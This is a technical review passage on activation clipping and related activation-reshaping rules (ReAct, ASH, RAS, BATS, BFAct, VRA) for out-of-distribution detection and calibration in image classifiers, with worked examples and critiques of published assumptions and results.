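A larger reduction in the activations matters only if it reaches the score. Let δ be the amount by which the mean reduction on OOD data exceeds that on ID data. Sun and colleagues take δ to be positive and the same for every unit. The logit of class i then falls by an extra

δ(Wᵢ₁ + Wᵢ₂ + … + Wᵢₘ)

on OOD data, where m is the number of units. If the weights of each class have a positive sum, every logit falls more on OOD data than on ID data.

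Treating δ as equal for all units is reasonable when OOD activations are averaged over many possible OOD datasets, as they are in the model. A single dataset, such as a collection of plant photographs, produces its highest activations in particular units, so the effect of clipping depends on those units' weights. If a class has a negative weight for an overactive unit, clipping that unit raises the class's logit.

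The condition on the sums is less well justified. Sun and colleagues say that one can assume it without loss of generality, because adding a large enough positive constant a to every entry of W makes the sums positive without changing the probabilities or the predicted class. This is correct for the probabilities, but it also adds a(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) to every logit, which changes the energy score by an amount that depends on the input's total activation.

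Applied to the worked example, the same trick produces several networks with identical probabilities for every input and different energy scores:

| Change to the weights | ID energy | OOD energy before clipping | OOD energy after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.54 | 8.32 | 2.70 |
| Add 1 to every weight | 5.54 | 12.92 | 4.30 |
| Subtract 2 from every weight | −0.46 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| Shift each unit's two weights so that they sum to zero | 1.59 | 1.87 | 0.75 |

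Adding 1 increases the gap between the ID input and the clipped OOD input from 0.84 to 1.24. Subtracting 2 gives the OOD input the lower energy score before clipping, and clipping then *raises* that score, narrowing the gap from 0.42 to 0.04. So the assumption loses generality when the detector uses the energy score. With the constant added, the theory describes a detector whose score also increases with total activation, and if the constant is very large, the class weights hardly affect the ranking.

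Trained networks also may not satisfy the condition as they stand. The training loss doesn't change if one unit's weights for all classes rise by the same amount, so the loss never pushes a unit's average weight away from zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training recipes for ResNets include, pulls that average towards zero. If the average reaches zero for every unit, all entries of W sum to zero, so the sums for the individual classes cannot all be positive. The last row of the table shows such a case. The two logits always average zero, so clipping cannot lower both. It lowers the energy score by bringing the OOD logits closer together, from (−1.85, 1.85) to (−0.35, 0.35).

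Sun and colleagues acknowledge that positive sums are sufficient but not necessary, and that their main experiments don't impose them. They add that clipping also helped when they enforced this condition by adding a constant, which they take as support for the theory. Sun (2023) repeats the argument unchanged in his dissertation, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*. The experiment supports the theory for the modified network, but it doesn't establish why clipping works in the original one, where something closer to the last row of the table may be happening.

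The argument establishes even less about softmax confidence, which depends on the differences between logits, because lowering all the logits can still widen those differences. In the original example network, the activations (1, 1, 1.9, 0) give logits of 5.9 and 3.8 and a confidence of 0.891. The third unit, which is above the cap, supports class 2, the runner-up. After clipping, the logits are 5 and 2, and the confidence rises to 0.953. The energy score falls from 6.02 to 5.05, so clipping can make an input score as more out-of-distribution on an energy detector while making the classifier more confident about it.

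The theory therefore gives a reason to expect clipping to improve separation by energy score, under assumptions that may not hold exactly. It doesn't show that clipping reduces overconfidence in the literal sense of lowering the probabilities that the classifier assigns to unfamiliar inputs. Confidence fell in the worked example because the overactive unit supported the leading class. That may well be the common case, since a very large activation tends to determine which class leads, but confirming it requires experiments.

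### Means and spreads

Average logits alone don't determine how well a detector works. AUROC and FPR95 depend on how much the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores overlap, which depends on the spread of each group as well as its mean. Guglielmo and Masana provide evidence that the spread can matter more.

They first checked whether OOD activations are larger. They sorted each input's penultimate activations by size, then averaged the values at each rank across a dataset. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the largest activations were higher on all OOD sets than on ID data, as Sun and colleagues had assumed. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest OOD activations were lower than the ID ones, and the smallest were higher. In such a network, a fixed cap mainly reduces activations on ID inputs, and the theory gives no reason to expect a benefit.

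They also tested a rule that resembles clipping, as part of their own method. It compares an input's largest activation with the average largest activation on ID data, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. It then lowers every activation that exceeds the corresponding average. On ImageNet, this lowered the mean energy score from 17.16 to 16.16 for ID images, but only from 12.31 to 11.85 for OOD images. The gap between the means shrank, contrary to what the theory predicts for clipping, but AUROC still rose by two points.

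The improvement came from a narrower spread of energy scores. Their standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.29 for ID images and from an average of 2.48 to 1.96 for OOD images, so the two groups overlapped less even though their means had moved closer together. Guglielmo and Masana found the same pattern with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. In each case, damping the high activations lowered the ID mean by more than the OOD mean, but average AUROC still rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

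Unlike ReAct, their rule sets a separate limit for each rank, so it can lower activations that a fixed cap of 1 would leave unchanged. The results therefore apply to ReAct only by analogy, but they show that suppressing large activations can help in ways other than lowering OOD scores more than ID scores. A cap also removes some of the chance variation in how strongly a network responds to different images, which could help with both ID and OOD inputs.

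### The original detection results

Sun and colleagues tested clipping with softmax confidence, the energy score, and ODIN, a variant of softmax confidence that slightly alters the input image and applies temperature scaling. The table gives the average FPR95 before and after clipping, with a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
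|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 56.71% → 53.81% | 80.72% → 75.45% | 66.95% → 58.28% |
| ODIN | 31.10% → 28.81% | 66.21% → 59.91% | 56.48% → 44.10% |
| Energy score | 35.60% → 32.91% | 71.93% → 59.61% | 58.41% → 31.43% |

Clipping improves all nine averages, and average AUROC also rises in all nine cases. With the energy score, the gain is 27 points on ImageNet, 12 on CIFAR-100 and less than 3 on CIFAR-10. The small gain on CIFAR-10 fits Guglielmo and Masana's finding that the largest OOD activations there are not unusually high, although the two groups used different networks and partly different OOD sets.

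The ReAct paper reports a 25.05-point improvement over unclipped ODIN, the best of the earlier methods on ImageNet. The energy score was slightly worse than ODIN there without clipping, but clipping made it far better than every other method compared. On CIFAR-10, however, clipped ODIN has a lower FPR95 than the clipped energy score, so Sun and colleagues' preference for energy depends on its results on the two larger label sets and on the convenience of having no settings to tune.

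On ImageNet, softmax confidence with clipping detects OOD inputs only about as well as the energy score without clipping. This may be because softmax confidence depends mainly on how far the top class is ahead of the next-highest classes. With a thousand classes, an overactive unit can raise the logits of many related classes at once. Clipping that unit lowers the whole group's logits towards those of the remaining classes, which lowers the energy score, but it may hardly change the order of the classes within the group or the gaps between them. Sun and colleagues report detection metrics for clipped softmax scores, not average confidence on OOD images, so their results don't measure how much clipping reduces overconfidence.

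Clipping changes the logits but doesn't determine which score to compute from them, and the best score also depends on the network, even without clipping. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) explains that the two standard scores treat the logits of classes other than the top one with opposite signs, so raising one of these logits raises the energy score but lowers the softmax confidence. The negative sign worked best for a ResNet-50d, a modified ResNet-50, and the positive sign for a MobileNetV3, a small network for mobile devices. For a Swin Transformer, the largest logit alone worked best.

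Scores that don't use the logits are harder to combine with clipping. Sun and colleagues consider the Mahalanobis score less compatible with ReAct for this reason. It measures how far h(x) lies from the average activations of each class, accounting for how the activations vary together. It also performed poorly on ImageNet, with an average FPR95 of 87.43%.

Clipping lowers FPR95 much more on some OOD sets than on others. On ImageNet with the energy score, FPR95 falls from 55.72% to 20.38% for the plant images of iNaturalist and from 59.26% to 24.20% for SUN, one of the two scenery sets. For Textures it falls only from 53.72% to 47.30%. Texture images may cause less of the overactivation that the cap removes, or they may cause it on units that matter less. The detection figures alone are not enough to tell which.

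With the CIFAR networks, clipping sometimes made detection worse. On LSUN-Crop, a set of cropped scene photographs, it raised the energy detector's FPR95 from 10.19% to 16.99% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 34.78% to 39.99% for the CIFAR-100 network. On LSUN-Resize, which contains shrunken scene photographs, it lowered FPR95 from 23.45% to 17.94% and from 73.57% to 54.47%, respectively. Whether clipping helped on these two sets thus depended on how the images were prepared. Sun and colleagues write that clipping consistently outperforms the unclipped scores, which is true of their averages but not of every OOD set.

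Clipping also helped other networks trained on ImageNet. For MobileNet-v2, a small network for mobile devices, it reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 62.39% to 45.02%. FPR95 also fell for the GroupNorm network, from 66.28% to 51.58%, and for the WeightNorm network, from 50.34% to 26.80%. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on mismatched BatchNorm statistics, since these two networks don't use BatchNorm. All of these are convolutional networks from before 2021, and results for newer architectures in later benchmarks are more mixed.

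### Why the penultimate layer

Nothing in the procedure requires the cap to sit at the end of the network. Sun and colleagues also applied it after each of the four groups of layers in a ResNet and measured the average FPR95 with the energy score:

| Where the cap applies | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 71.93% | 58.41% |
| After group 1 | 90.86% | 84.83% |
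| After group 2 | 84.12% | 76.25% |
| After group 3 | 73.40% | 63.87% |
| After group 4 (ReAct) | 59.61% | 31.43% |

By this measure, clipping after any of the first three groups is worse than not clipping, and clipping earlier does more harm. Clipping helps only after the fourth group. AUROC follows the same pattern, except that on ImageNet, clipping after group 3 gives 86.46%, slightly above the unclipped network's 86.17%.

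Sun and colleagues explain this by the similarity of ID and OOD activations in the early layers. Where the two are similar, a cap removes information from both, since OOD inputs have no excess activation to remove. The cap's position probably also matters because every later layer receives values that differ from those in training, and the resulting errors can accumulate. Only one linear map follows the penultimate layer, so a cap there subtracts from each logit the sum of the removed amounts, each multiplied by its weight.

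## What clipping does to accuracy and calibration on familiar data

Capping penultimate-layer activations changes each class's logit by a different amount, so it can change the predicted class as well as the OOD score. Suppose a network has three penultimate units, each capped at 1. The output weights are (2, 0, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1.5, 1.5) for class 2, and the input is a familiar picture from class 1.

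| | Activations | Logits | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | (1.8, 0.8, 0.9) | (3.6, 2.55) | class 1 | 0.741 |
| After clipping | (1.0, 0.8, 0.9) | (2.0, 2.55) | class 2 | 0.634 |

Class 1 starts with a lead of 1.05. Clipping removes 0.8 from the first unit, which costs class 1 a total of 1.6 and class 2 nothing, so the answer becomes wrong. In general, the lead of class k over class j shrinks by

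Σᵢ (Wₖᵢ − Wⱼᵢ) · max(0, hᵢ − c)

and class j overtakes class k if this is larger than the original lead.

Class 1's score falls below class 2's here because all of class 1's support comes from one strongly active unit, while class 2's comes from two moderately active ones. If the picture had belonged to class 2, the same cap would have corrected a mistake. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how many errors clipping introduces and how many it corrects, which has to be measured.

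### Accuracy at each threshold

Sun and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy at every percentile where they measured detection. This table gives the changes in percentage points relative to the unclipped ResNet-50.

| Percentile p | Accuracy | Change | FPR95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 75.08% | – | 58.41% | – |
| 99 | 75.12% | +0.04 | 44.57% | −13.84 |
| 95 | 74.76% | −0.32 | 35.39% | −23.02 |
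| 90 | 73.75% | −1.33 | 31.43% | −26.98 |
| 85 | 72.91% | −2.17 | 34.08% | −24.33 |
| 80 | 71.93% | −3.15 | 41.51% | −16.90 |
| 65 | 67.14% | −7.94 | 74.62% | +16.21 |
| 10 | 1.22% | −73.86 | 74.70% | +16.29 |

The accuracy gain of 0.04 points at p = 99 amounts to 20 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which is too few to call an improvement. Clipping the top 1% of activations therefore has almost no effect on accuracy, but it gives about half of the FPR95 reduction that clipping at p = 90 does.

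When the clipped logits are used for both classification and OOD detection, p = 95 looks like a better choice than the usual 90. It achieves about 85% of the FPR95 reduction seen at p = 90 (23.0 of 27.0 points) with about a quarter of the accuracy loss (0.32 of 1.33 points). Below p = 90, accuracy and detection both get worse. Sun and colleagues did not consider accuracy when choosing p.

A loss of 1.33 points in accuracy means 665 fewer correct answers on the 50,000 images. A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of familiar images would reject 2,500 of them. But a system can pass rejected images to a person, while the errors that clipping introduces go unnoticed.

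Accuracy falls slowly at first as p decreases. At p = 65, clipping lowers more than a third of all activations to the cap, and the network still classifies two thirds of the images correctly. At p = 10, nine in ten activations equal 0.06, so the final layer receives almost the same vector for every image. Accuracy drops to 1.22%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes.

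### Clipped activations for the score, original ones for the class

Sun and colleagues point out that a system can avoid the accuracy loss altogether by using the clipped activations only for the OOD score. If the input passes, the system computes the class from the original h(x). The earlier layers run only once. For a ResNet-50, with 2,048 penultimate units and a thousand classes, the second pass through the output layer takes about two million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the whole network needs.

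Every accepted input then gets the same class and confidence that the unmodified network would have given it. In the worked example for ReAct, clipping lowered the OOD input's confidence from 0.976 to 0.668. If a lower threshold had let that input through, this system would report 0.976. At p = 90, about 31% of the OOD images in the ImageNet tests passed the detector, and this remedy leaves the network as overconfident about them as it was without clipping.

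If the class is taken from the original logits and the confidence from the clipped ones, the two may refer to different classes. In the two-class example, the original prediction is class 1, but the clipped confidence of 0.634 belongs to class 2. Reporting class 1 with its own clipped probability, 0.366, would be consistent, but the reported class would then be the less likely of the two.

This remedy probably also explains why some benchmark tables show no loss of accuracy. In the main results of Zhang and colleagues, every post-hoc method, including ReAct, has the same ID accuracy: 95.06% on CIFAR-10, 77.25% on CIFAR-100, 86.37% on the 200-class subset of ImageNet and 76.18% on ImageNet. Even the standard deviations over three training runs match. Clipping is very unlikely to leave accuracy unchanged to two decimals on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues describe post-hoc methods as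 post-processors that turn the base classifier's output into an OOD score, which suggests that the reported accuracies are those of the unmodified classifier. Such a table therefore isn't evidence that clipped logits classify as well as the original ones.

In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) object to handling the two tasks separately, which they call a "cumbersome parallel setup". They want one set of activations to serve both. This objection seems weak for a change to the penultimate layer, where only one matrix multiplication has to run twice. It is stronger for changes earlier in the network, because all the later layers have to run twice.

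### The cost of pruning and rank replacement

If a system uses one set of activations for both tasks, the loss of accuracy matters when choosing between methods. Djurisic and colleagues proposed ASH, which sets most of an input's activations to zero and keeps or adjusts the rest. Guglielmo and Masana proposed Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), which replaces each activation with the average in-distribution value at its rank. All figures in this table are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

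| Change to the activations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at p = 95 | 75.08% | 74.76% | 0.32 |
| Clipping at p = 90 | 75.08% | 73.75% | 1.33 |
| ASH, lowest 65% set to zero | 76.13% | 76.01% | 0.12 |
| ASH, lowest 90% set to zero | 76.13% | 74.98% | 1.15 |
| ASH, lowest 65% set to zero, the rest made equal | 76.13% | 74.12% | 2.01 |
| RAS | 76.17% | 76.04% | 0.13 |

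The baseline accuracies differ by about a point, so the drops in accuracy are easier to compare than the final accuracies. Djurisic and colleagues overlook this when they write that ReAct lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75%. The 76.13% is their own baseline, but the 73.75% matches the figure in the ReAct paper, where the baseline was 75.08%. Combining the two makes the drop 2.38 points instead of 1.33.

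ASH still performs better than ReAct in this comparison. The version that removes 90% of the activations and scales up the rest has an average FPR95 of 22.8% on the four OOD sets that Sun and colleagues used, compared with 31.4% for clipping at p = 90, and it loses slightly less accuracy. The version that makes the remaining activations equal detects OOD inputs about as well (22.7%) but loses more accuracy than clipping does. Pruning 99% of the activations lowers accuracy to 65.0%.

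Djurisic and colleagues also tested a variant that removed the lowest 65% of activations and replaced the others with random numbers between 0 and 10. Accuracy was still 72.2%. Much of the information about the class therefore lies in *which* units are strongly active. A cap mostly preserves this information while discarding how active those units are, which helps explain why such large changes reduce accuracy so little.

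ASH gets 74.1% accuracy when it makes the top 35% of activations equal and sets the others to zero. Clipping with ReAct at p = 65 also makes roughly the top 35% equal but leaves the weaker ones unchanged, and accuracy falls to 67.1%. This suggests that a low cap reduces accuracy partly by making weak activations matter more relative to strong ones. The comparison is loose because ASH sets its percentile separately for each image, while ReAct uses one cap for all images.

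Scaling up the activations that survive pruning doesn't change the predicted class, if one ignores the constants b, but it does change the softmax probabilities. Djurisic and colleagues attribute the unchanged accuracy to an unchanged softmax output, which is incorrect. Their scaling factor is always at least e, about 2.7. Multiplying a two-class logit lead of 1.05 by e raises the confidence from 0.741 to 0.946. So this version of ASH can improve detection by energy score while making the softmax probabilities more extreme.

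RAS lowers accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.13 points. On the OOD sets that Guglielmo and Masana used, its FPR95 with this network was 40.9%, slightly better than the 42.5% they measured for clipping. Across the eight combinations of data and network for which they report accuracy, the largest loss is 0.21 points, on the 200-class subset of ImageNet, and accuracy rises slightly in two cases. Accuracy falls from 95.06% to 95.03% on CIFAR-10 and stays at 81.14% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

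RAS, ReAct and similar methods all kept average accuracy close to that of the unmodified network on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions. Clipping therefore doesn't seem to make this classifier much more fragile when familiar objects appear in poor-quality images.

### Clipping to improve calibration

In *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, Tao, Dong and Xu (2024) use a cap for a different purpose, which is to improve calibration on familiar inputs. For ReLU activations, their operation is the same as ReAct's min(h, c), but they don't cite ReAct. They describe their method as the first to calibrate a network by modifying its features. For features that can be negative, they also apply a lower limit of −c. The paper's formula swaps the two limits, so applied as written it would set every feature to −c.

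The main difference from ReAct is the choice of the cap, c. The chosen value is the one that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood on labelled in-distribution (ID) validation images, the same quantity that training usually minimises. This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. An image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum being averaged, while one whose correct class gets 0.9 adds only 0.1. Lowering the cap helps as long as it reduces the loss on confident mistakes by more than it increases the loss on correct answers.

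Tao and colleagues motivate their method with a comparison like the one in the activation plots of Sun and colleagues, except that both groups of images are familiar. They compared a ResNet-50's wrong and correct answers on CIFAR-10, using only answers given with more than 95% confidence. For the wrong answers, some units were much more active on average, and the distribution of activations had a thicker upper tail. OOD inputs need not follow this pattern. In Guglielmo and Masana's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they had lower activation peaks than ID inputs. A cap that mainly lowers confidence in mistakes on familiar images may therefore have little effect on OOD images.

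### The entropy argument

The entropy of a classifier's output measures how evenly it spreads probability across the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Tao and colleagues argue that clipping raises entropy more for confident mistakes than for confident correct answers.

Tao and colleagues model the inputs to the last ReLU as normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so half the activations are zero. They then derive the entropy of the activations before and after clipping, and the difference depends only on σ and the clipping threshold c. If this difference grows with σ, clipping must change the entropy more for misclassified inputs, which have a larger σ. The paper states this as a theorem, but the proof is incomplete. Tao and colleagues couldn't show analytically that the derivative with respect to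 σ is always positive, so they plotted it for several values of c, and it was positive in those plots. The theorem is also about the entropy of the activations, which doesn't determine the entropy of the class probabilities that calibration depends on.

They therefore also measured the entropy of the softmax output. It rose from 0.082 to 0.572 for the confident mistakes and from 0.003 to 0.153 for the confident correct answers. The increase was about three times as large for the mistakes, as expected from the argument.

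This doesn't show that the larger spread is the reason, because the mistakes were already less certain before clipping. Temperature scaling doesn't use the activations, but it would also affect the mistakes more. In a two-class calculation with the same starting entropies, dividing all logits by 2 raises entropy by about 0.27 for the mistakes and 0.09 for the correct answers, again a ratio of about three. Clipping should therefore be judged by whether it calibrates a network better than temperature scaling does.

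### Calibration error and accuracy

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Tao and colleagues sort predictions into 15 bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a fifth of all predictions fall in a bin with 95% mean confidence and 90% accuracy, that bin adds one percentage point to the ECE.

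| Data and network | Chosen cap c | ECE before | ECE after clipping | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 4.34% | 1.10% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 17.52% | 3.98% | 5.72% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.40 | 20.99% | 3.28% | 5.15% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.06 | 3.69% | 1.74% | 2.08% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 3.45 | 6.66% | 3.08% | 1.65% |
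| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 1.73 | 2.72% | 1.36% | 1.92% |

Clipping lowers the ECE of all ten convolutional networks in this comparison, and it beats temperature scaling on nine of them. These results are better evidence for the method than the entropy argument, though some margins are tiny, such as 0.96% against 0.98% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The exception is the DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, where temperature scaling is clearly better and combining the two methods gives an ECE of 1.19%.

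The cap reduces calibration error much less in networks that are not already overconfident. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, the ECE stays at 2.97%. For the vision transformer ViT-L-16 on ImageNet, it falls only from 5.24% to 5.04%. Tao and colleagues explain this by the number of very confident predictions. The ResNet-50 made 4,687 with more than 95% confidence, and the transformer made 44.

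Accuracy hardly changes at these caps. On six CIFAR networks, the change ranges from a loss of 0.21 points to a gain of 0.13. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, accuracy falls from 95.05% to 94.93%. Clipping that network's logits instead gives a similar ECE of 1.21% but lowers accuracy to 94.62%, perhaps because two classes tie whenever both their logits exceed the cap. Clipping two layers before the penultimate one lowers accuracy to 78.12% and raises the ECE to 14.42%.

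Calibration is much more sensitive to the cap than accuracy is, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the probabilities are still usable. When Tao and colleagues lowered the cap on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from 0.23 to 0.15, accuracy stayed close to its original level, but the ECE rose above 25% because the network had become underconfident. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was below about 70%, while its accuracy was nearly 95%.

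ReAct's usual cap is much lower than the one that gives the best calibration. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Tao and colleagues chose c = 2.06 for calibration, while Sun and colleagues use c = 1.00 for ReAct. If activations have a similar scale in the two networks, 2.06 lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles, where clipping lowers accuracy by at most about 0.3 points and FPR95 is between 35% and 45%. A cap of 1.00 detects OOD inputs better but may make the network underconfident on familiar ones. Sun and colleagues don't report calibration error.

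A system can apply both caps to the same h(x), using 1.00 for the OOD score and 2.06 for the reported confidence. This should improve calibration on familiar images. Tao and colleagues tested their method only on ID images, so it is not known whether this would also lower the confidence on OOD images that pass the detector.

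## Other rules for reshaping the activations

A cap is one of many functions that can change the penultimate activations before a detector computes its score. Zhao and colleagues compare such functions by their multiplier,

θ(z) = f(z)/z

where z is an activation and f(z) is the value that replaces it. A multiplier of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative multiplier reverses its contribution to every logit. For ReAct, θ(z) is 1 up to the cap c and c/z above it, so with c = 1 an activation of 4 gets a multiplier of 0.25.

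This notation suits element-wise rules, which apply the same function to each activation separately. Other rules use a multiplier that depends on the whole vector, so they may scale an activation of 4 differently in two images.

The examples below reuse the four-unit network from the worked example for ReAct, with output weights (2, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1). Its ID input has activations (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2), and its OOD input has (0.2, 0.1, 4.0, 0.3).

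### Smooth caps and separate caps

BFAct, which Kong and Li introduced in 2023, borrows the Butterworth filter from signal processing. Its multiplier falls gradually instead of changing abruptly at the cap:

θ(z) = 1/√(1 + (z/t)²ᴺ)

BFAct's threshold t corresponds to ReAct's c, and N controls how steep the fall is. With N = 1, f(z) approaches t as z grows, so the rule is a smooth cap. With N = 2 or more, f(z) peaks near t and then falls back towards zero, so BFAct comes closer to deleting large activations than to capping them. For t = 1, an activation of 4 becomes 0.97 with N = 1 but only 0.25 with N = 2, which is less than the output for an activation of 0.3.

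The exact shape of the rule seems to matter little on convolutional networks. Zhao and colleagues ran ReAct and BFAct with the original papers' settings on eight OOD sets for ImageNet. Average FPR95 was 42.3% for ReAct and 43.9% for BFAct on a ResNet-50, and 54.2% and 52.9%, respectively, on a MobileNet-v2.

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each unit its own limits instead of one cap for all units. The method, BATS, computes these limits from the learned shift β and scale γ of a batch-normalisation layer, which are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's normalised values on training data. BATS limits each value to between β − kγ and β + kγ before the ReLU. With k = 2, a unit with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 gets an upper limit of 0.4, while one with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 gets an upper limit of 2. The trained network already stores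 β and γ, so setting the limits requires a choice of k but no images.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the benefit to a narrower spread of scores. Extreme activations are rare in training, so the classifier handles them poorly, and they stretch the lower tail of the ID scores, where the detector's threshold lies. Limiting them reduces the variance but also shifts the mean. If a unit's values follow a normal distribution, the paper's formulas give 52% of the original variance for k = 1, and the mean activation after the ReLU falls by 0.08 standard deviations. For k = 2, the variance is 92% of the original and the mean hardly changes. BATS lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet by up to 5.11 points compared with the best earlier methods.

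### Suppressing low values as well

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, ask which function of a single activation would best separate ID from OOD data. They look for a function g that makes the mean of g(z) on ID data exceed its mean on OOD data by as much as possible, while changing ID activations as little as possible. Formally, they minimise

E_ID[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_ID[g(z)] − E_OOD[g(z)])

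where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Written as an integral over z, this can be minimised separately at each value of z. Setting the derivative with respect to g(z) to zero gives

g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_OOD(z)/p_ID(z))

where p_ID and p_OOD are the densities of activations on the two kinds of data. The best function raises values that are more common on ID data and lowers those that are more common on OOD data. With λ = 0.5, a value twice as common on OOD data drops by 0.5, and one half as common rises by 0.25.

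Xu and colleagues estimated the two densities for ImageNet and several OOD sets. The resulting function lowers high activations, as ReAct does, but it also lowers the lowest ones and raises those in between. VRA approximates this function by setting activations below a lower threshold to zero, leaving the middle ones unchanged and capping those above an upper threshold. VRA+ also adds a constant to the middle ones. Both thresholds are percentiles of ID activations. Xu and colleagues chose the lower one between the 50th and 70th percentiles, so VRA sets at least half of a typical ID image's activations to zero.

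The following table applies these rules to the example network, with t = c = 1 and, for VRA, a lower threshold of 0.25.

| Rule | OOD activations afterwards | ID energy | OOD energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.1, 4.0, 0.3) | 3.54 | 8.32 |
| ReAct | (0.2, 0.1, 1.0, 0.3) | 3.54 | 2.70 |
| BFAct, N = 1 | (0.20, 0.10, 0.97, 0.29) | 2.78 | 2.64 |
| BFAct, N = 2 | (0.20, 0.10, 0.25, 0.30) | 2.93 | 1.52 |
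| VRA | (0, 0, 1.0, 0.3) | 3.43 | 2.54 |
| VRA+, adding 0.5 | (0, 0, 1.0, 0.8) | 5.40 | 2.95 |

All five rules rank the ID input above the OOD input. VRA+ creates the widest gap because it can make a moderately high activation larger than an extreme one. Here it raises the ID input's two strong activations from 0.9 and 0.8 to 1.4 and 1.3, above the cap it applies to the OOD input's activation of 4.0.

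The derivation has a gap because its target is the mean activation, while a detector uses a score computed from the logits. Raising an activation raises a class's logit only if the weight connecting them is positive.

### An optimal rule, with and without OOD data

Zhao and colleagues include the output weights in their derivation. Apart from the constant b, the largest logit is the sum of the contributions wᵢzᵢ, where wᵢ is the predicted class's weight for unit i. They divide the range from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile of activation values into 100 intervals of equal width. For each image, they add up the contributions of the activations in each interval. This gives a vector I of 100 numbers, which sum to the image's largest logit, excluding b and the contributions of the few activations outside the range.

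A rule assigns one multiplier θₖ to each interval, so the new largest logit is Σₖ θₖIₖ, provided the predicted class stays the same. Zhao and colleagues choose the multipliers that maximise the mean of this logit on ID data minus its mean on OOD data. They fix the length of θ so that uniform scaling can't widen the gap. The optimal θ points in the direction of the mean vector of Iₖ values on ID data minus the mean vector on OOD data.

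Suppose there are only three intervals, for low, middle and high activations, with mean contributions of (2, 6, 3) on ID data and (2.5, 3, 2.5) on OOD data. Subtracting the OOD means from the ID means gives (−0.5, 3, 0.5), and scaling this vector to length √3 gives multipliers of about (−0.28, 1.69, 0.28). Middle activations gain weight, high ones lose most of theirs, and low ones count against the predicted class.

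With iNaturalist as the OOD data and a ResNet-50, the optimal curve closely resembles the multipliers of ReAct, BFAct and VRA. The main difference from VRA is that low values get a negative multiplier instead of zero. Ten or fewer intervals are enough to get most of the improvement. Even a single interval, which only removes the top and bottom 0.1% of values, helps a lot. This agrees with the ReAct result for clipping only the top 1%.

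There is usually no OOD data to fit a detector on, so Zhao and colleagues drop the OOD term and make θ proportional to the mean ID vector alone. In the example, this gives (0.49, 1.48, 0.74), which still gives the middle values the most weight but no longer reverses the low values. They justify this by arguing that the OOD vector points in almost the same direction as the ID vector for difficult OOD data and is much shorter for easy data, so the part of it that points in another direction is small in both cases.

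The two versions differ by less than half a point of AUROC on seven of eight OOD sets. On the eighth, ImageNet-O, whose images were selected for confident mistakes, the version fitted to OOD data reaches 70.2% and the ID-only version 59.3%. The reported lengths and angles explain the gap. The mean ImageNet-O vector is 0.91 times as long as the ID vector and points in nearly the same direction, so subtracting it removes most of the ID vector. What is left comes mostly from their small difference in direction, and it points roughly 50 degrees away from the ID vector, compared with about 12 degrees for iNaturalist. The approximation is therefore weakest for OOD data that most resemble ID data.

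"Optimal" here means only the best among element-wise rules, as measured by the gap between mean logits. On the ResNet-50, the ID-only rule with the energy score had an FPR95 of 39.8%, better than ReAct's 42.3% but worse than VRA's 38.0%.

Two results suggest very different limits on what an element-wise rule could achieve if the OOD data were known. Xu and colleagues report near-perfect detection when they compute g from the actual densities, even if they estimate these from 1% of the data. The rule that Zhao and colleagues fitted to SUN, one of the scenery sets, reached an AUROC of only 92.9%. Different objectives may explain part of this gap.

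### What a theory based on information adds

In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) extend a theory they first published in 2025. They study how the best function for reshaping activations changes with the assumed distribution of OOD activations.

Mondal and colleagues replace each activation z with a random value drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread both depend on z. They optimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new values' distributions on ID and OOD data, together with an *information bottleneck* term, which favours new values that retain little information about z except what helps to tell ID from OOD. A weight α sets the strength of the bottleneck. The resulting equations have no closed-form solution, so they solve them numerically, assuming that ID activations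 are normally distributed and that units are independent.

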